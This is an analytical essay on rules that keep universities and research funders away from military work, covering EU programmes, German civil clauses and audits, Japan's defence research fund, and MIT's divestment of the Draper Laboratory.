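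The EU's rule also does not exclude defence companies as participants. Agustín Sabio-Vera, writing in Altmann and colleagues' collection about Spanish universities, cites journalists who found Israeli defence firms, including Israel Aerospace Industries, in EU-funded projects. They reported that Horizon Europe and European Defence Fund money had in some cases benefited companies whose technology was reportedly in use in Gaza. IIIM's 5-15 rule would have kept the institute from working with such a firm, while the EU's rule restricts only the purpose of the joint project.

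The European Defence Fund is the EU's separate programme for defence research and development, so an applicant with a military aim can apply there instead of abandoning or disguising the idea. The civilian rule therefore protects the civilian budget from defence projects more than it reduces defence research. The German university rectors' conference used similar reasoning when it warned that opening civilian programmes to dual-use work could divert money from civilian research.

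The Commission has been trying to loosen the separation. After its 2024 white paper, it published a rearmament plan in March 2025 under which the European Innovation Council, which finances new companies, and a planned investment fund would support dual-use technologies. In July 2025 it proposed a successor to Horizon Europe that would admit dual-use research from 2028. This change needs the agreement of the European Parliament and the Council, which together made the present rule stricter than the Commission had wanted.

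### Whether a clause causes the choice it records

IIIM might have had no military projects even without its policy. All the staff supported the policy, the institute had civilian sponsors, and its home country had no army to offer contracts. The nuclear physicists who chose CERN may also never have wanted military work.

A founder's clause may matter more once the people who wrote it have left or money is short. A new director who wants a defence contract must change a public rule, and opponents have a text to defend. DESY's directors had to open a debate about their rule before they could do anything else. Nobody can observe this effect while everyone agrees with the rule, so a lack of conflict in a clause's early years is weak evidence of how strong it is.

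The clause can also affect who joins. Alexander Glazov, a physicist at DESY, argues that many colleagues chose fundamental physics because it was not military, and that some would have to choose between their beliefs and their jobs if the laboratory changed course. If he is right, the rule attracts people who would have avoided military work anyway. They might have done civilian research at another laboratory too, in which case the rule affects where they work but not what they study.

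The EU rule is the restriction most likely to have changed research topics, because the Commission had wanted a looser rule and some applicants would presumably have used it. If dual-use projects become eligible in 2028, researchers could compare the proposals that the same institutions submit before and after. But European governments are also raising their defence budgets, so a rise in military proposals could reflect the new money as much as the new rule.

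## German university civil clauses and what project audits found

After 1945, the Allies imposed the first German civil clause on the technical university in Berlin-Charlottenburg, whose military technology department had worked for the Nazi war effort. The University of Bremen passed its own resolution in 1986, decades after Japan's national science council made a similar commitment. Students and trade unions campaigned for more clauses, and the number of universities with one rose from 12 in 2009 to more than 70, according to *Civil Clause (Zivilklausel)*, a guide by the University of Paderborn's student union (AStA).

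From 2014, the state of North Rhine-Westphalia required its universities to write a civil clause into their constitutions. A later state government abolished this requirement in 2019 and, in *Hochschulgesetz mit Begründungen* (2019), counted it among the central controls from which it wanted to free universities. The total of 70 therefore probably includes universities that adopted a clause only because the law required one.

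### Who decides whether a project is civilian

A civil clause is usually a sentence or two in a university's constitution. The senate, an elected body of professors, other staff and students, can amend the constitution. Until July 2026 Paderborn's clause committed research, teaching, study and knowledge transfer exclusively to "civilian and peaceful purposes". It did not mention funders, so a defence ministry grant for research on treating burns would not obviously have broken it. The student union's guide nevertheless describes civil clauses in general as ruling out contracts with the military or defence companies.

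Bremen's rule covers money as well as purposes. Green members of the state parliament quoted it in questions that the state government, called the Senat, answered in *Pentagon-Projekt* (Bremer Senat, 2014). The university rejects any part in research with a military use or aim, and calls on its members to refuse topics and funds that can serve armaments purposes. Members are also to discuss publicly any topics and funds that could serve armaments research, and to turn them down if necessary. The words "can" and "could" make the rule wide enough to cover the radar study, but it only "calls on" members to refuse, so the decision stays with the researcher.

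The researcher who wants the grant is the first to judge whether a project complies with a civil clause. If a radar engineer, for example, sees no conflict, they sign the contract without informing a committee. The University of Bremen did not introduce a procedure for doubtful projects until 21 August 2012, 26 years after its civil clause resolution.

In Bremen, the university itself judges whether a project fits its civil clause, and neither the federal nor the state government does so in its place. In 2013, members of the federal parliament from the left-wing party Die Linke asked about American military money at German universities. The government's reply, *Aufträge von US-Militärs an öffentliche Hochschulen und Forschungseinrichtungen* (Bundesregierung, 2013), referred them to the states, which are responsible for universities. The state of Bremen then told its own parliament that the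 decision was up to the university. In the case that had prompted the questions, the university had decided that no review was necessary.

### Bremen searches its own contracts

In 2012 the university reviewed its outside funding for projects the clause might affect. It had run 4,370 projects from 2003 to 2011 but had no complete database of them, so it could not check them all and searched only for research and development contracts worth more than €20,000. It found 11 projects relevant to the clause, worth about €1.858 million in total.

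| Project | Company | Value | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technologies for the upper stage of the Ariane 5 rocket | EADS Space Transportation | €742,846 | 2003–2012 |
| Gas sensor to detect microbes on the International Space Station | Astrium | €293,199 | 2010–2012 |
| Checking system requirements and diagnosing faults in system tests | Airbus | €250,903 | 2003–2007 |
| Wireless control for electric cargo loading | Airbus | €138,000 | 2007–2009 |
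| Bremen office for the European earth observation programme | Astrium | €87,599 | 2006–2008 |
| The same office | OHB | €87,399 | 2006–2008 |
| Moving a data network to newer technology | Astrium | €75,000 | 2008 |
| Development test with optical diagnostics | EADS Space Transportation | €71,000 | 2005–2008 |
| Payload designs for LISA, a planned gravitational-wave observatory | Astrium | €54,000 | 2007–2011 |
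| Satellite sensors for atmospheric chemistry | Astrium | €37,337 | 2008 |
| Study on detecting people who are shooting | Rheinmetall | €20,400 | 2009 |

The state government listed the 11 projects as relevant to the clause and did not claim that any of them violated it. The 11 are 0.25% of the 4,370, but this is not a violation rate, because they are not established violations and the university never examined all of the 4,370.

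The search seems to have selected contracts by company more than by topic. Airbus, Astrium and EADS Space Transportation all belonged to the aerospace group EADS, which also had a large defence business. Together they account for nine of the 11 contracts and 94% of the money. This would explain why a microbe sensor and a gravitational-wave observatory appear on the list. Only the Rheinmetall study has a plainly military or police subject, and it makes up about 1% of the total. Its value was €400 above the threshold, so the search would have missed a slightly cheaper study of the same subject.

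The search also missed the project that embarrassed the university a year later. The US Air Force paid Bremen about €29,420 in 2011 for research on meteor dust. The project was above the threshold and within the period, but the state government did not explain why it was not among the 11. The payment may not have counted as a research and development contract, or the university may have left it out as basic research.

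Even a perfect search could not have shown whether the clause kept Rheinmetall away or Bremen had little the company wanted to buy.

### Meteor dust and the Pentagon

On 25 November 2013 the broadcaster Norddeutscher Rundfunk (NDR) and the newspaper Süddeutsche Zeitung revealed that the US defence department had been funding research at German universities. Bremen was among them, and its civil clause made it the most awkward case.

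The Bremen researchers measured the light that metals emit at heights of 70 to 140 kilometres to work out how much meteor dust enters the atmosphere. They used Sciamachy, an instrument on the European environmental satellite Envisat. The project ran from 2009 to 2013. The Department of the Air Force contributed $40,000 in 2011 and the Department of Defense another $40,000 in 2012, and the university spent the money on a doctoral post.

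The university regarded the project as pure basic research and saw no need for a review under the clause, so it never put the project before its committees. The new procedure for doubtful cases came into force after the project's approval and could not have prompted a review. In January 2014 the state government reported that it knew of nothing to suggest a breach.

One can read the project as harmless science. The researchers published their results in journals, a thesis on the subject is freely available online, and the state government described the work as a basis for understanding the global climate. An air force may have reasons to be interested in the upper atmosphere, but nothing known about the project suggests a weapon. By the *Frascati Manual*'s definition, it was basic research regardless of who funded it.

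The Die Linke members of parliament saw it as proof that the university had systematically undermined its own commitment for years. They had a point about the procedure. The clause, as the Greens quoted it, covers funds as well as topics, has no exemption for basic research, and calls for public discussion of anything that could serve armaments research. The university classified the project as basic research and so skipped the discussion in which somebody might have challenged that classification.

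Both readings are partly right. A committee would probably have approved the meteor project, so not consulting one probably changed nothing in this case. But a university that reviews projects only when researchers classify them as needing review will also miss projects that a committee would have refused. One line of research is too little evidence to support the charge of systematic evasion.

The amounts are also in dispute. The Die Linke members listed payments of $40,000, $135,485 and $120,000 for the project and said Bremen's American military funding went back to 2003. The Bremer Senat accounted for only $80,000, although the Greens had also asked about earlier projects. The federal government neither confirmed nor corrected the larger figures.

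The dates help distinguish selection from steering. Two of the three journal articles that the state government cited appeared in 2008, three years before the first payment it acknowledged. If its account is complete, the researchers were already studying the subject, which points to selection. If the Die Linke members were right about 2003, American money may have paid for the early articles too, which would make them weak evidence of what the group would have studied without it. In either case, the group would have lost a doctoral post by refusing the money in 2011, though another funder might have replaced it, since climate research has many civilian sponsors.

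### American money at 22 institutions

NDR and the Süddeutsche Zeitung counted at least 22 universities and research institutes that had received about $10 million from the Pentagon's budget since 2000. That averages roughly $700,000 a year, or a little over $30,000 a year per institution. The Die Linke members named many of the projects in their questions, and the subjects vary so much that one can learn little about military research from the total.

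Some of the work was closely related to weapons. Chemists at the Ludwig Maximilian University in Munich worked on producing sodium nitrotetrazolate, which the members described as research on better explosives. The Air Force spent $68,198 at Marburg on research into how insects find their way at night, to guide the design of sensors for very small aircraft. But a Pentagon medical research programme also gave Hamburg's university hospital $900,000 for work on hereditary tumours, and the European University Viadrina received $3,740 for "lodging".

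The list also had errors. It included $18,975 for a Max Planck institute of international law, but the German federal government replied that, to its knowledge, the institute had never received the money.

A rule that checks only who signs a university's contracts would have missed some of this research, because the signatory would have been an American university. Max Planck scientists worked on optical sensors for magnetic fields as partners of Harvard, which held the grant from DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. Another Max Planck group had the same arrangement with Stanford. To catch such cases, a rule would have to trace the money to its original source, as IIIM's policy in Iceland tries to do with its limit on partners' military projects.

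The federal government's reply contains one fairly clear case of a funder steering research. The Alfred Wegener Institute, a polar research centre, had developed software that detects whales from the heat of their breath, so that ships can avoid harming them with underwater noise. After the institute presented it at a conference, the US Office of Naval Research asked whether it would also work in warmer waters. The institute applied for a grant to find out and received $267,427. The funder raised the question, but the researchers only had to test software they already had. This fits Myers's finding that scientists change topics for funding mostly when the new topic is very close to their own.

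Official descriptions of such work need to be read with care, as do the descriptions researchers give different funders of the same project. The government described three projects at a Fraunhofer institute as research on transparent protection for vehicles (safety glass). One was titled "Mesoscale Mechanics of Reactive Materials for Enhanced Target Effects", which sounds more like research on what a weapon does to its target.

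Germany's own defence ministry has also paid for research at Rostock, Göttingen, Konstanz and Tübingen, which have all adopted civil clauses. These payments do not necessarily breach the clauses, which may restrict only the purpose of research, but they show that a university with a civil clause can still receive military funding.

The federal government saw no problem in any of this. It described a considerable share of the American projects as basic research and said it had no objection in principle to defence research at public institutions, which it said could also stimulate civilian research. It pointed out that Germany's constitution protects freedom of research and provides for the armed forces. This reply addresses the complaint that universities should not do such work, but not the narrower complaint against Bremen, which had promised not to do it.

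### Bavaria bans the clauses

Critics of civil clauses also argue that they are unlawful because they stop researchers from choosing their own subjects. During a July 2024 debate recorded in the Bayerischer Landtag's *Protokollauszug 26. Plenum* (2024), a supporter of Bavaria's law to promote the armed forces called the clauses unconstitutional, citing a 2014 resolution by the Deutscher Hochschulverband, an association of university academics. The law, which took effect on 1 August 2024, allows the military use of research results and forbids universities to limit their research to civilian uses. Under the law, universities were also to cooperate with the armed forces, and the science ministry could compel them to if the forces applied and national security required it.

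The education union GEW and other opponents challenged the law through a procedure that lets any citizen ask the Bavarian constitutional court to review a law. GEW Bayern's *Verfassungsgericht stoppt Zwang zur Bundeswehr-Kooperation an Hochschulen* (2026) puts the number of claimants at 200. On 3 March 2026 the court struck down the ministry's power to compel cooperation, because only the federal parliament may legislate on defence, but left the general instruction to cooperate in place (Bayerischer Verfassungsgerichtshof, *Pressemitteilung zur Entscheidung des Bayerischen Verfassungsgerichtshofs vom 3. März 2026*, 2026).

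The court did not rule on whether the ban on civil clauses was constitutional, because it found that part of the complaint inadmissible. The claimants had not shown that the ban violated a fundamental right. In the court's view, the ban favours individual researchers, since it only prevents a university from stopping inventors who want to put their results to military use. The claimants also argued that the ban takes away universities' power to set their own rules, but the court replied that only a holder of the right to academic self-government could raise this, and none of the claimants was a university or faculty.

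The ban therefore stands, but a Bavarian university could still challenge it. Paderborn's student union said the ruling allows states to ban civil clauses, but the court did not go that far. The court also did not decide whether a university that adopts a clause violates its researchers' freedom.

The ban's immediate effect on research may be small. Four Bavarian universities (Würzburg, Bayreuth and two in Munich) appear in the 2013 list with Pentagon projects worth at least $3.7 million, more than a third of the national total. Their researchers were taking military money long before the state barred universities from prohibiting it. The ban matters more for how universities can respond if students or staff later campaign for a clause.

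### Two senates loosen their rules

The Landtag Nordrhein-Westfalen's *Gesetz betreffend die Stärkung der Hochschullandschaft* (2026), the state's university law of 21 July 2026, allows universities to commit themselves in their constitutions to the goal of a peaceful, democratic and sustainable society that is secure "internally and externally". This is a much weaker commitment than a civil clause, because a university could cite external security as a reason for defence research. Six days earlier, the Social Democratic group (SPD-Fraktion im Landtag Nordrhein-Westfalen) had asked for a binding rule in *Hochschulen nicht stärker steuern, sondern stärker machen* (2026) and criticised the bill for omitting one.

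On 8 July 2026, without waiting for the law, Paderborn's senate voted to change the sentence that committed the university exclusively to civilian and peaceful purposes. A draft that the student union had published a few days earlier read, "The University of Paderborn contributes to a peaceful and democratic society," but the senate adopted a wording that members had introduced shortly before the vote. In its *Stellungnahme Zivilklausel* (2026), the student parliament called the result a de facto abolition of the clause.

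According to the student parliament, the university's leadership justified the change mainly by claiming that civil clauses are unconstitutional. It relied on an employment lawyer on its own staff and did not consult a specialist in constitutional law. The student parliament suspected that the constitutional argument was a pretext. The real motive may have been money, since the student union's guide warned that a university with a strict clause might lose access to government funding for dual-use research. If so, the leadership expected the clause to reduce the university's funding, and so to have some effect on its research.

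Kassel, in the neighbouring state of Hesse, followed on 4 November, when its senate voted to change its civil clause (dpa-AFX, *Uni Kassel ändert Zivilklausel*, 2026). The old clause had also demanded exclusively civilian purposes. The draft before the senate no longer ruled out military research (Hog, *Zivilklauseln unter Druck*, 2026). It encouraged staff to contribute to peaceful coexistence and to keep in mind how hard it is to separate civilian from potentially military uses. In a student ballot, 82% had voted to keep the clause, and hundreds of employees, including nearly 50 professors, had signed a petition for it, according to *Zivilklausel Uni Kassel* (Zivile Uni Kassel, 2026), a statement by staff who opposed the change.

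Supporters of the change at Kassel argued that nobody can now draw a clear line between civilian and military research. Stefan Stache, who represents a trade union list in the senate, replied that armies have always been able to use civilian goods, and that research should be judged by its purpose. That test works for a project with a stated purpose, such as the Rheinmetall study, but it is less useful in a case like the meteor dust research, where the researchers and the sponsor may have had different purposes.

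Under the new wording, researchers judge their own projects. Bremen's researchers largely did the same until 2012, even though the university had one of the strictest civil clauses in the country. The effect of the new wording at Kassel and Paderborn therefore depends on whether anyone there enforced the old rule.

### What a comparison of universities would need

Neither the Bremen audit nor the Pentagon list compares similar universities with and without a clause. In 2019 Paderborn's student parliament asserted that the state's compulsory clause had kept universities from doing military research, but it offered no figures. The Pentagon list shows $295,485 for Bremen, even on the higher figures, and about $3.2 million for Würzburg, but this gap could come entirely from the universities' different research strengths. Nearly all the Würzburg projects are in semiconductor physics, which DARPA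 and the US Navy were eager to fund, while Bremen's was a study of the atmosphere.

North Rhine-Westphalia offers a better test because its legislature imposed the clauses on universities that might not have chosen them. A researcher could compare defence contracts at its universities before 2014, from 2014 to 2019 and afterwards with those at similar universities in states that did not require clauses. If the clauses worked, defence contracts should have fallen in North Rhine-Westphalia relative to the other states. A rise at universities just across the state border would suggest that the work had moved there.

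Researchers can now run the same test in reverse at Paderborn and Kassel by measuring how much faster military contracts grow there than at comparable universities that have kept a strict clause. The comparison is needed because German defence spending is rising fast, which could increase military contracts at any university. Either study would need complete records of who paid for what, which Bremen did not have when it tried to audit itself in 2012.

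## Japan's universities and the defence ministry's research fund

Japan has a yearly count of university researchers' applications for defence money, which the German cases lack. Its defence ministry opened a research fund to universities in 2015, the national science council objected to the fund in 2017, and the council softened its position in 2022. If scientists' own declarations affect what they do, applications should have fallen after 2017 and recovered after 2022. Both happened, but the fund itself, university finances and the war in Ukraine make it harder to attribute these changes to the declarations.

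### What the Science Council asked for

The Science Council of Japan is the country's national academy, founded in 1949 by scientists who regretted their profession's part in the war. In 1950 it declared that scientists would "never" again take part in research for war purposes, and in 1967 it made the same pledge about research for military purposes.

The Science Council of Japan affirmed both pledges in its *Statement on Research for Military Security* (March 2017). It objected that the new fund selected projects for their likely value to future defence equipment, and that defence officials, not outside experts, supervised the research once it was under way. It feared that the government would influence the direction of research and keep results secret.

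The statement says that each university "should create a system to review research proposals" with possible military uses and judge whether they are technically and ethically appropriate, but it does not tell universities to refuse the money. It also asks academic societies to write guidelines for their fields and calls for more civilian research funding. It names no penalty, and the Council could hardly have imposed one. *Science for Society, Yes, but How?* (Odanaka, 2025) explains that the Council gives advice, while two other bodies distribute public research grants. The statement was therefore not binding, and any restriction on funding sources had to come from a university.

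Universities set different rules on applying to the fund. Shinshu University, in central Japan, did not let its researchers apply until November 2025. Nagoya University lets them apply but tells anyone who wants to take part to contact its research safety office about three weeks ahead (notice on the 2026 call, 2026).

### What the ministry offered

The fund pays for what the ministry calls basic research. In an article on the fund's creation, Asonuma (2015), an official at the ministry's procurement agency, wrote that the line between civilian and defence technology was blurring and that the ministry wanted to bring in good dual-use technology. The agency sets the themes, 23 in 2026, and each applicant picks one. According to the agency's guide to the 2026 call (2026), outside experts choose the projects, ministry staff do not intervene in the content, and researchers may publish freely.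 Grants run from ¥13 million a year to ¥2 billion over five years.

The defence ministry uses "basic" more loosely than the *Frascati Manual* does. The ministry's introduction to the fund excludes research whose only aim is the search for truth. A physicist with a new theory of friction would have to connect it to one of the agency's themes.

Opponents distrust the promise of freedom. *Stop the Military Mobilisation That Deceives Researchers* (2026), an editorial in the Communist Party newspaper Shimbun Akahata, points out that researchers must license their results to the state free of charge if it asks. Researchers who are free to publish everything can therefore still have no say over military use of their work.

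### Twelve years of applications

The table's data for 2015 to 2025 come from the defence ministry's *Applications to the Security Technology Research Promotion Programme in Fiscal 2025* (2025), and those for 2026 from press reports. Years are Japanese fiscal years, which begin in April.

| Year | Fund's budget (¥ billion) | Applications from universities | Applications from companies and public institutes | Universities' share |
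|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 0.3 | 58 | 51 | 53% |
| 2016 | 0.6 | 23 | 21 | 52% |
| 2017 | 11.0 | 22 | 82 | 21% |
| 2018 | 10.1 | 12 | 61 | 16% |
| 2019 | 10.1 | 9 | 92 | 9% |
| 2020 | 9.5 | 9 | 111 | 8% |
| 2021 | 10.1 | 12 | 79 | 13% |
| 2022 | 10.1 | 11 | 91 | 11% |
| 2023 | 11.2 | 23 | 96 | 19% |
| 2024 | 10.4 | 44 | 159 | 22% |
| 2025 | 11.4 | 123 | 217 | 36% |
| 2026 | about 12.9 | 291 | 269 | 52% |

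The yearly figures count the same categories of institution. Through 2025, the ministry used a single definition of "universities" that included technical colleges and shared inter-university institutes. The 2026 figure comes from the defence minister, Shinjiro Koizumi, as reported in J-CAST News's *Defence Minister Koizumi Welcomes Surge in University Applications* (2026). He described it as more than twice the previous year's number and about seven times the number two years before, which fits the counts of 123 for 2025 and 44 for 2024.

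The largest early fall in university applications, from 58 to 23, came in 2016, before the Council's statement. Ethical objections probably had little to do with it, because applications from everyone else fell by the same proportion. The fund had accepted only nine of 109 proposals in its first year, and many applicants may have decided that a bid was not worth writing. The pledges of 1950 and 1967 had not stopped universities from submitting 58 applications in 2015.

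The better evidence for an effect comes from 2017, when the ministry raised the budget about eighteenfold. Applications from companies and public institutes almost quadrupled, while those from universities went from 23 to 22. If university applications had grown at the same rate, there would have been about 90. The Council published its statement a week before that fiscal year began, and its committee had been at work since at least 2016, so universities would have known of the dispute. Part of the gap may exist because larger grants for longer projects suit companies better. But university applications then fell further and stayed near ten a year for five years, while the budget held steady. That is hard to explain without some reluctance specific to universities.

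### An application is not a research project

These figures measure willingness to apply for the ministry's money, but most applicants don't get it. In 2026 the fund chose 30 of 291 university proposals. The other 261 were either funded elsewhere, continued with the researchers' existing resources, or never began. According to Asia Education Review, the fund had accepted only 28 university applications in total up to 2023, fewer than in 2026 alone.

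The ministry counts each proposal by the lead researcher's employer. If a company leads a proposal and a university chemist does half the laboratory work, the proposal counts as the company's. Nagoya's notice covers partners as well as leaders, which suggests that university researchers sometimes join proposals led by others. Universities led 75 of 591 proposals between 2017 and 2022, but the number they worked on could have been considerably higher.

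A rise from 11 applications to 291 could also be misread. It could mean that university scientists have taken up defence topics, or only that scientists who already had suitable projects have another fund to apply to.

### What the abstainers probably did

In the earlier example, a ban took away money that the radar engineers' group depended on. By contrast, most Japanese researchers who stayed away from the fund after 2017 had never received anything from it, so they had nothing to replace. They most likely carried on with the same work and the same civilian grants, which is consistent with Myers's finding that scientists rarely change topic for an ordinary grant. Their reluctance to apply may have prevented extra work, or a drift towards the agency's themes among people who would otherwise have applied.

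The ministry still had its ¥10 billion a year, and companies and public institutes were eager for it. Because the agency set the themes regardless of who applied, the universities' absence probably changed who did the research more than what the ministry could choose from. The projects may have been worse without university scientists, but application counts don't measure their quality.

*Universities and Military Research* (2026), an editorial in the regional newspaper Shinano Mainichi Shimbun, reports that Shinshu University had refused to allow applications to the fund for fear that the military would use the results. The university lifted this ban in November 2025, and in the next round the fund chose three of its projects, including one on storing hydrogen and methane at normal pressure. The call closed in May 2026, and six months is little time to build a competitive research programme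 from nothing, so the researchers had probably worked in these areas already. If so, the ban had kept defence money out of Shinshu without keeping its researchers away from subjects that interest the ministry. It may still have slowed their work, since somebody evidently thought the extra money was worth having.

Research paid for with civilian money can also reach the defence ministry. Under a government matching scheme, other ministries run research projects that fit a list of defence needs and share the results with the defence ministry. The Cabinet Secretariat's list of matched research projects for 2026 includes ¥34.7 billion for energy, ¥65 billion for sensing and ¥30.1 billion for computing, which together come to about ten times the defence fund's budget. These sums are whole civilian budgets, not defence spending, and national research institutes do much of the work. Still, a university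 scientist who turns down the defence fund and takes a civilian contract could be supplying results to the same ministry. American military research offices, which paid for work at German universities with civil clauses, may also sponsor research in Japan that the fund's counts don't include.

### Did the Council reverse itself?

Asia Education Review reports that in July 2022 the Council called it "unrealistic" to separate technologies that can serve defence from those that cannot, or to judge every case by the same criteria. The magazine describes this as a reversal that essentially approved dual-use research.

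"Reversal" may be too strong a word. The 2017 statement asked universities to review proposals one by one and did not forbid dual-use research, and the Council can reject uniform criteria while still wanting such reviews. The reported passages do not withdraw the objections to the fund, and the fund's opponents still cite the 2017 text. It is therefore unclear whether the Council itself would call this a reversal, but the effect on universities depends more on how their presidents interpret the news. A president who wanted to allow applications could now cite the Council, whatever the Council had meant.

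### Why applications rose

University applications rose from 11 to 23 in the first round after the Council's change. But the larger increases came two and three years later, which suggests that the change was not the only cause.

Some causes would have affected every applicant. A ministry official credited the ministry's efforts to promote the fund, according to Sputnik's *Applications for Japanese "Military Research" Funding Surge* (2026), a Russian state agency's summary of a Kyodo report. Akahata blames the same efforts, which it calls persistent lobbying. The war in Ukraine may also have made defence work more respectable. However, applications from companies and public institutes roughly tripled between 2022 and 2026. At that rate, universities would have sent 33 applications in 2026, but they sent 291. If the 2022 call ran in spring, as later ones did, universities applied after the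 February invasion but while the Council's old position was still in place, and they sent one application fewer than the year before. One round is weak evidence, though, and attitudes may have changed slowly.

Critics of the fund prefer a financial explanation. The Shinano Mainichi notes that the state's core grants to national universities have fallen since 2004, and Times Higher Education's *Japanese universities 'cautiously commit' to defence research* (2026) cites financial pressure alongside geopolitical instability. A shortage of money explains why a university would want the funding, but it explains the timing less well, since universities were already short of money in 2019, when they submitted nine applications.

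The timing of changes to the fund's terms is more revealing. Until 2025 the ministry commissioned the research, which universities said discouraged them from applying. That year it added a subsidy for projects that researchers pursue on their own initiative, and university applications nearly tripled. In 2026 it added medical research, including the treatment of wounds and post-traumatic stress, and medicine and medical engineering supplied 11 of the 47 chosen projects, more than any other field. Both changes fitted the fund more closely to the work scientists wanted to do. But neither alone explains the rise in applications. Only 14 of the projects chosen in 2026 were subsidies, and even if a quarter of that year's university applications had been medical, the other 218 or so would have far exceeded the 2025 total.

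The Council's political position also weakened. In 2020 the governing Liberal Democratic Party proposed turning it from a state body into a separate corporation that would be more useful to policymakers and have outside organisations help recommend its members. Parliament passed the law in June 2025, and the change took effect in October 2026. Odanaka, an officer of the Council, argues that the reform was presented as a grant of independence but gives the government more control. The Shinano Mainichi links the weakened Council to the rush of applications. The 2025 call closed on 21 May, before the law passed, and the 2026 call closed before the new corporation existed, so universities could have responded to five years of political pressure but not to the new body's conduct.

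Koizumi concluded from the 2026 figures that academia's attitude to defence had "clearly" changed. A scheme planned for 2027 could test that conclusion. According to Shimbun Akahata's *Universities to Be Commissioned for Weapons Research* (2026), the ministry wants to pay universities for research on weapons development itself. Most researchers who came to the present fund because it now supports their own civilian projects would probably avoid the new scheme, while those who no longer object to military work, or who need the money despite objecting, would probably apply to both.

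## Divested laboratories and the boycott of missile-defence money

In three American cases, historians and journalists tracked staff, contracts or budgets after a university or its scientists turned away military research. MIT divested its main missile-guidance laboratory. Stanford sold its research institute and banned secret research on campus. In the 1980s, thousands of scientists pledged to refuse money from a missile-defence programme.

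Some campaigners in these cases wanted the research to stop, while others accepted that the government would get it done somewhere but did not want a university to supply its name, staff and students. Time's *M.I.T. and the Pentagon* reported in 1969 that selling the laboratories might please moderates who thought weapons research out of place at a university, but not radicals, who wanted the work to end whoever ran it.

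### MIT's year of trial

Charles Stark Draper founded MIT's Instrumentation Laboratory in the early 1930s. It became a leading centre for inertial guidance, which steers a vehicle using onboard measurements of its acceleration and rotation, so an enemy has no signal to jam. The laboratory designed the guidance for the Navy's Polaris and Poseidon missiles and for the Apollo spacecraft. In 1969 it received about $27 million, half its budget, from the Pentagon, according to The Harvard Crimson's *M. I. T. Lab Head Draper Retires Following Shift in Research Policy*. Most of the other half came from NASA.

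Student protests focused on Poseidon, a missile that could send several warheads to separate targets. In April 1969 MIT's president, Howard Johnson, appointed a panel to review the laboratory. Bridger (2011), in *Scientists and the Ethics of Cold War Weapons Research*, reconstructed the panel's hearings from MIT's archives. Experts told the panel that if MIT stopped its Poseidon work, research on multiple warheads would continue at Raytheon and General Electric, at a higher cost. George Kistiakowsky, a former presidential science adviser who had resigned from his Pentagon posts over Vietnam, thought dismantling the laboratory would probably result only in somewhat "inferior guidance for Poseidon".

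The panel recommended that MIT keep the laboratory and shift it towards civilian work. The linguist Noam Chomsky, a radical member of the panel, also opposed separation, because MIT could restrict the research only while it owned the laboratory. That autumn MIT's governing body announced that MIT would take on no new work on "systems that are intended for operational deployment as military weapons". MIT would still develop technology with defence uses, and the existing Poseidon work continued. Draper lost his post as director to Charles Miller, a civil engineer who had applied computers to urban problems.

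This rule, like many German civil clauses, concerned the purpose of research, not its sponsor. Unlike Bremen before 2012, MIT had a committee to apply its rule. The committee reviewed proposals from the Instrumentation Laboratory and from Lincoln Laboratory, MIT's other large defence laboratory, against nine criteria, including the potential for civilian use and the absence of an immediate link to a weapons system. Some laboratory staff called it the "morals committee". Dual-use projects were hard to judge. Time reported that the review panel had split over vertical take-off aircraft, which the majority defended as a way to speed up intercity travel. Chomsky expected governments to use them mainly against insurgents.

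The plan also needed civilian money. Draper warned that some investigators would leave without it, and administrators agreed that the money would have to come from Washington, where the Nixon administration was cutting budgets. In March 1970 Ascher Shapiro, whose Fluid Mechanics Laboratory was the model for converting military laboratories, unexpectedly supported separation. He told the faculty that converting the two large laboratories would only intensify the competition for scarce funds. To replace its Pentagon income, the Instrumentation Laboratory would have had to compete with other civilian researchers for about $27 million a year.

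Johnson abandoned the attempt in May 1970. He said MIT had no right to "hurt the capability of the laboratory" with a restriction that neither the laboratory nor its sponsors would accept. The ban on new weapons work had lasted about eight months. Its clearest effect on any weapon was to delay the laboratory's proposal to design guidance for Trident I, the Navy's next missile, while officials considered whether the work met the new standard.

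### Draper Laboratory after the separation

MIT first turned the laboratory, by then named after Draper, into a division with its own board. On 1 July 1973 the laboratory became an independent non-profit company. Its administrators transferred every government contract from MIT to the new company, according to *Draper at 25*, the laboratory's own anniversary history by Morgan, O'Connor and Hoag. The Navy had already made the laboratory responsible for the whole Trident I guidance system in 1971, so MIT had stopped applying its ban there before it gave up ownership.

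The later figures in this table come from Morgan and colleagues, Wiltshire's *Draper Lab Retains MIT Connection*, and the Center for Land Use Interpretation's *Draper Lab, Massachusetts*.

| | As part of MIT | As an independent company |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | More than 2,000 at the height of Apollo | Just over 2,000 in 1988, 1,104 in 1995, about 1,400 more recently |
| Military work | About half of the budget in 1969 | Main activity in 1979, and most of the work more recently |
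| Missile guidance | Polaris, Poseidon | Trident I, MX, Trident II |
| Ties to MIT | Owned by MIT | A third of the board and more than 300 students in 1979 |

The laboratory became more military after MIT divested it, although the end of Apollo would have pushed it in that direction anyway. The MX missile, which first flew in 1983, could carry up to ten warheads, and the students had objected to Poseidon's multiple warheads. The laboratory's new civilian work stayed close to its existing expertise. Its engineers adapted the Apollo computer to fly a jet and then designed control systems for the Space Shuttle. Given the switching costs that Myers measured, urban research was probably too far from that expertise to be a realistic goal.

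The sponsor's needs affected the laboratory's size far more than the campus ban did. Bridger mentions some staff reductions just after the separation, but the workforce halved only after 1988, when Trident II development was ending and defence budgets were falling. In 1994 a Navy agreement allowed defence agencies to order up to $210 million of work over three years. Independence had also let the laboratory charge a fee on its contracts and use the money for research that its own engineers proposed.

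MIT kept many of its ties to Draper. Under an agreement made at the separation, MIT graduate students could do their thesis research at the laboratory, and 725 completed degrees this way over the next 25 years. Wiltshire found that the MIT catalogue described the laboratory's field as "guidance control of aerospace and marine vehicles", while the laboratory's annual report listed Trident I and cruise missiles.

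The historian Stuart Leslie, whom Bridger quotes, concluded that "In every way that mattered, nothing had changed except on paper." He is right about the research, almost all of which moved but stayed in the neighbourhood. If the aim was to withhold MIT's endorsement, his verdict is too harsh. MIT no longer approved or managed missile contracts, and its comptroller had warned that losing the laboratories could cost it $12 million in extra overheads. But MIT still sent hundreds of students to the laboratory, so it had withdrawn only part of its support.

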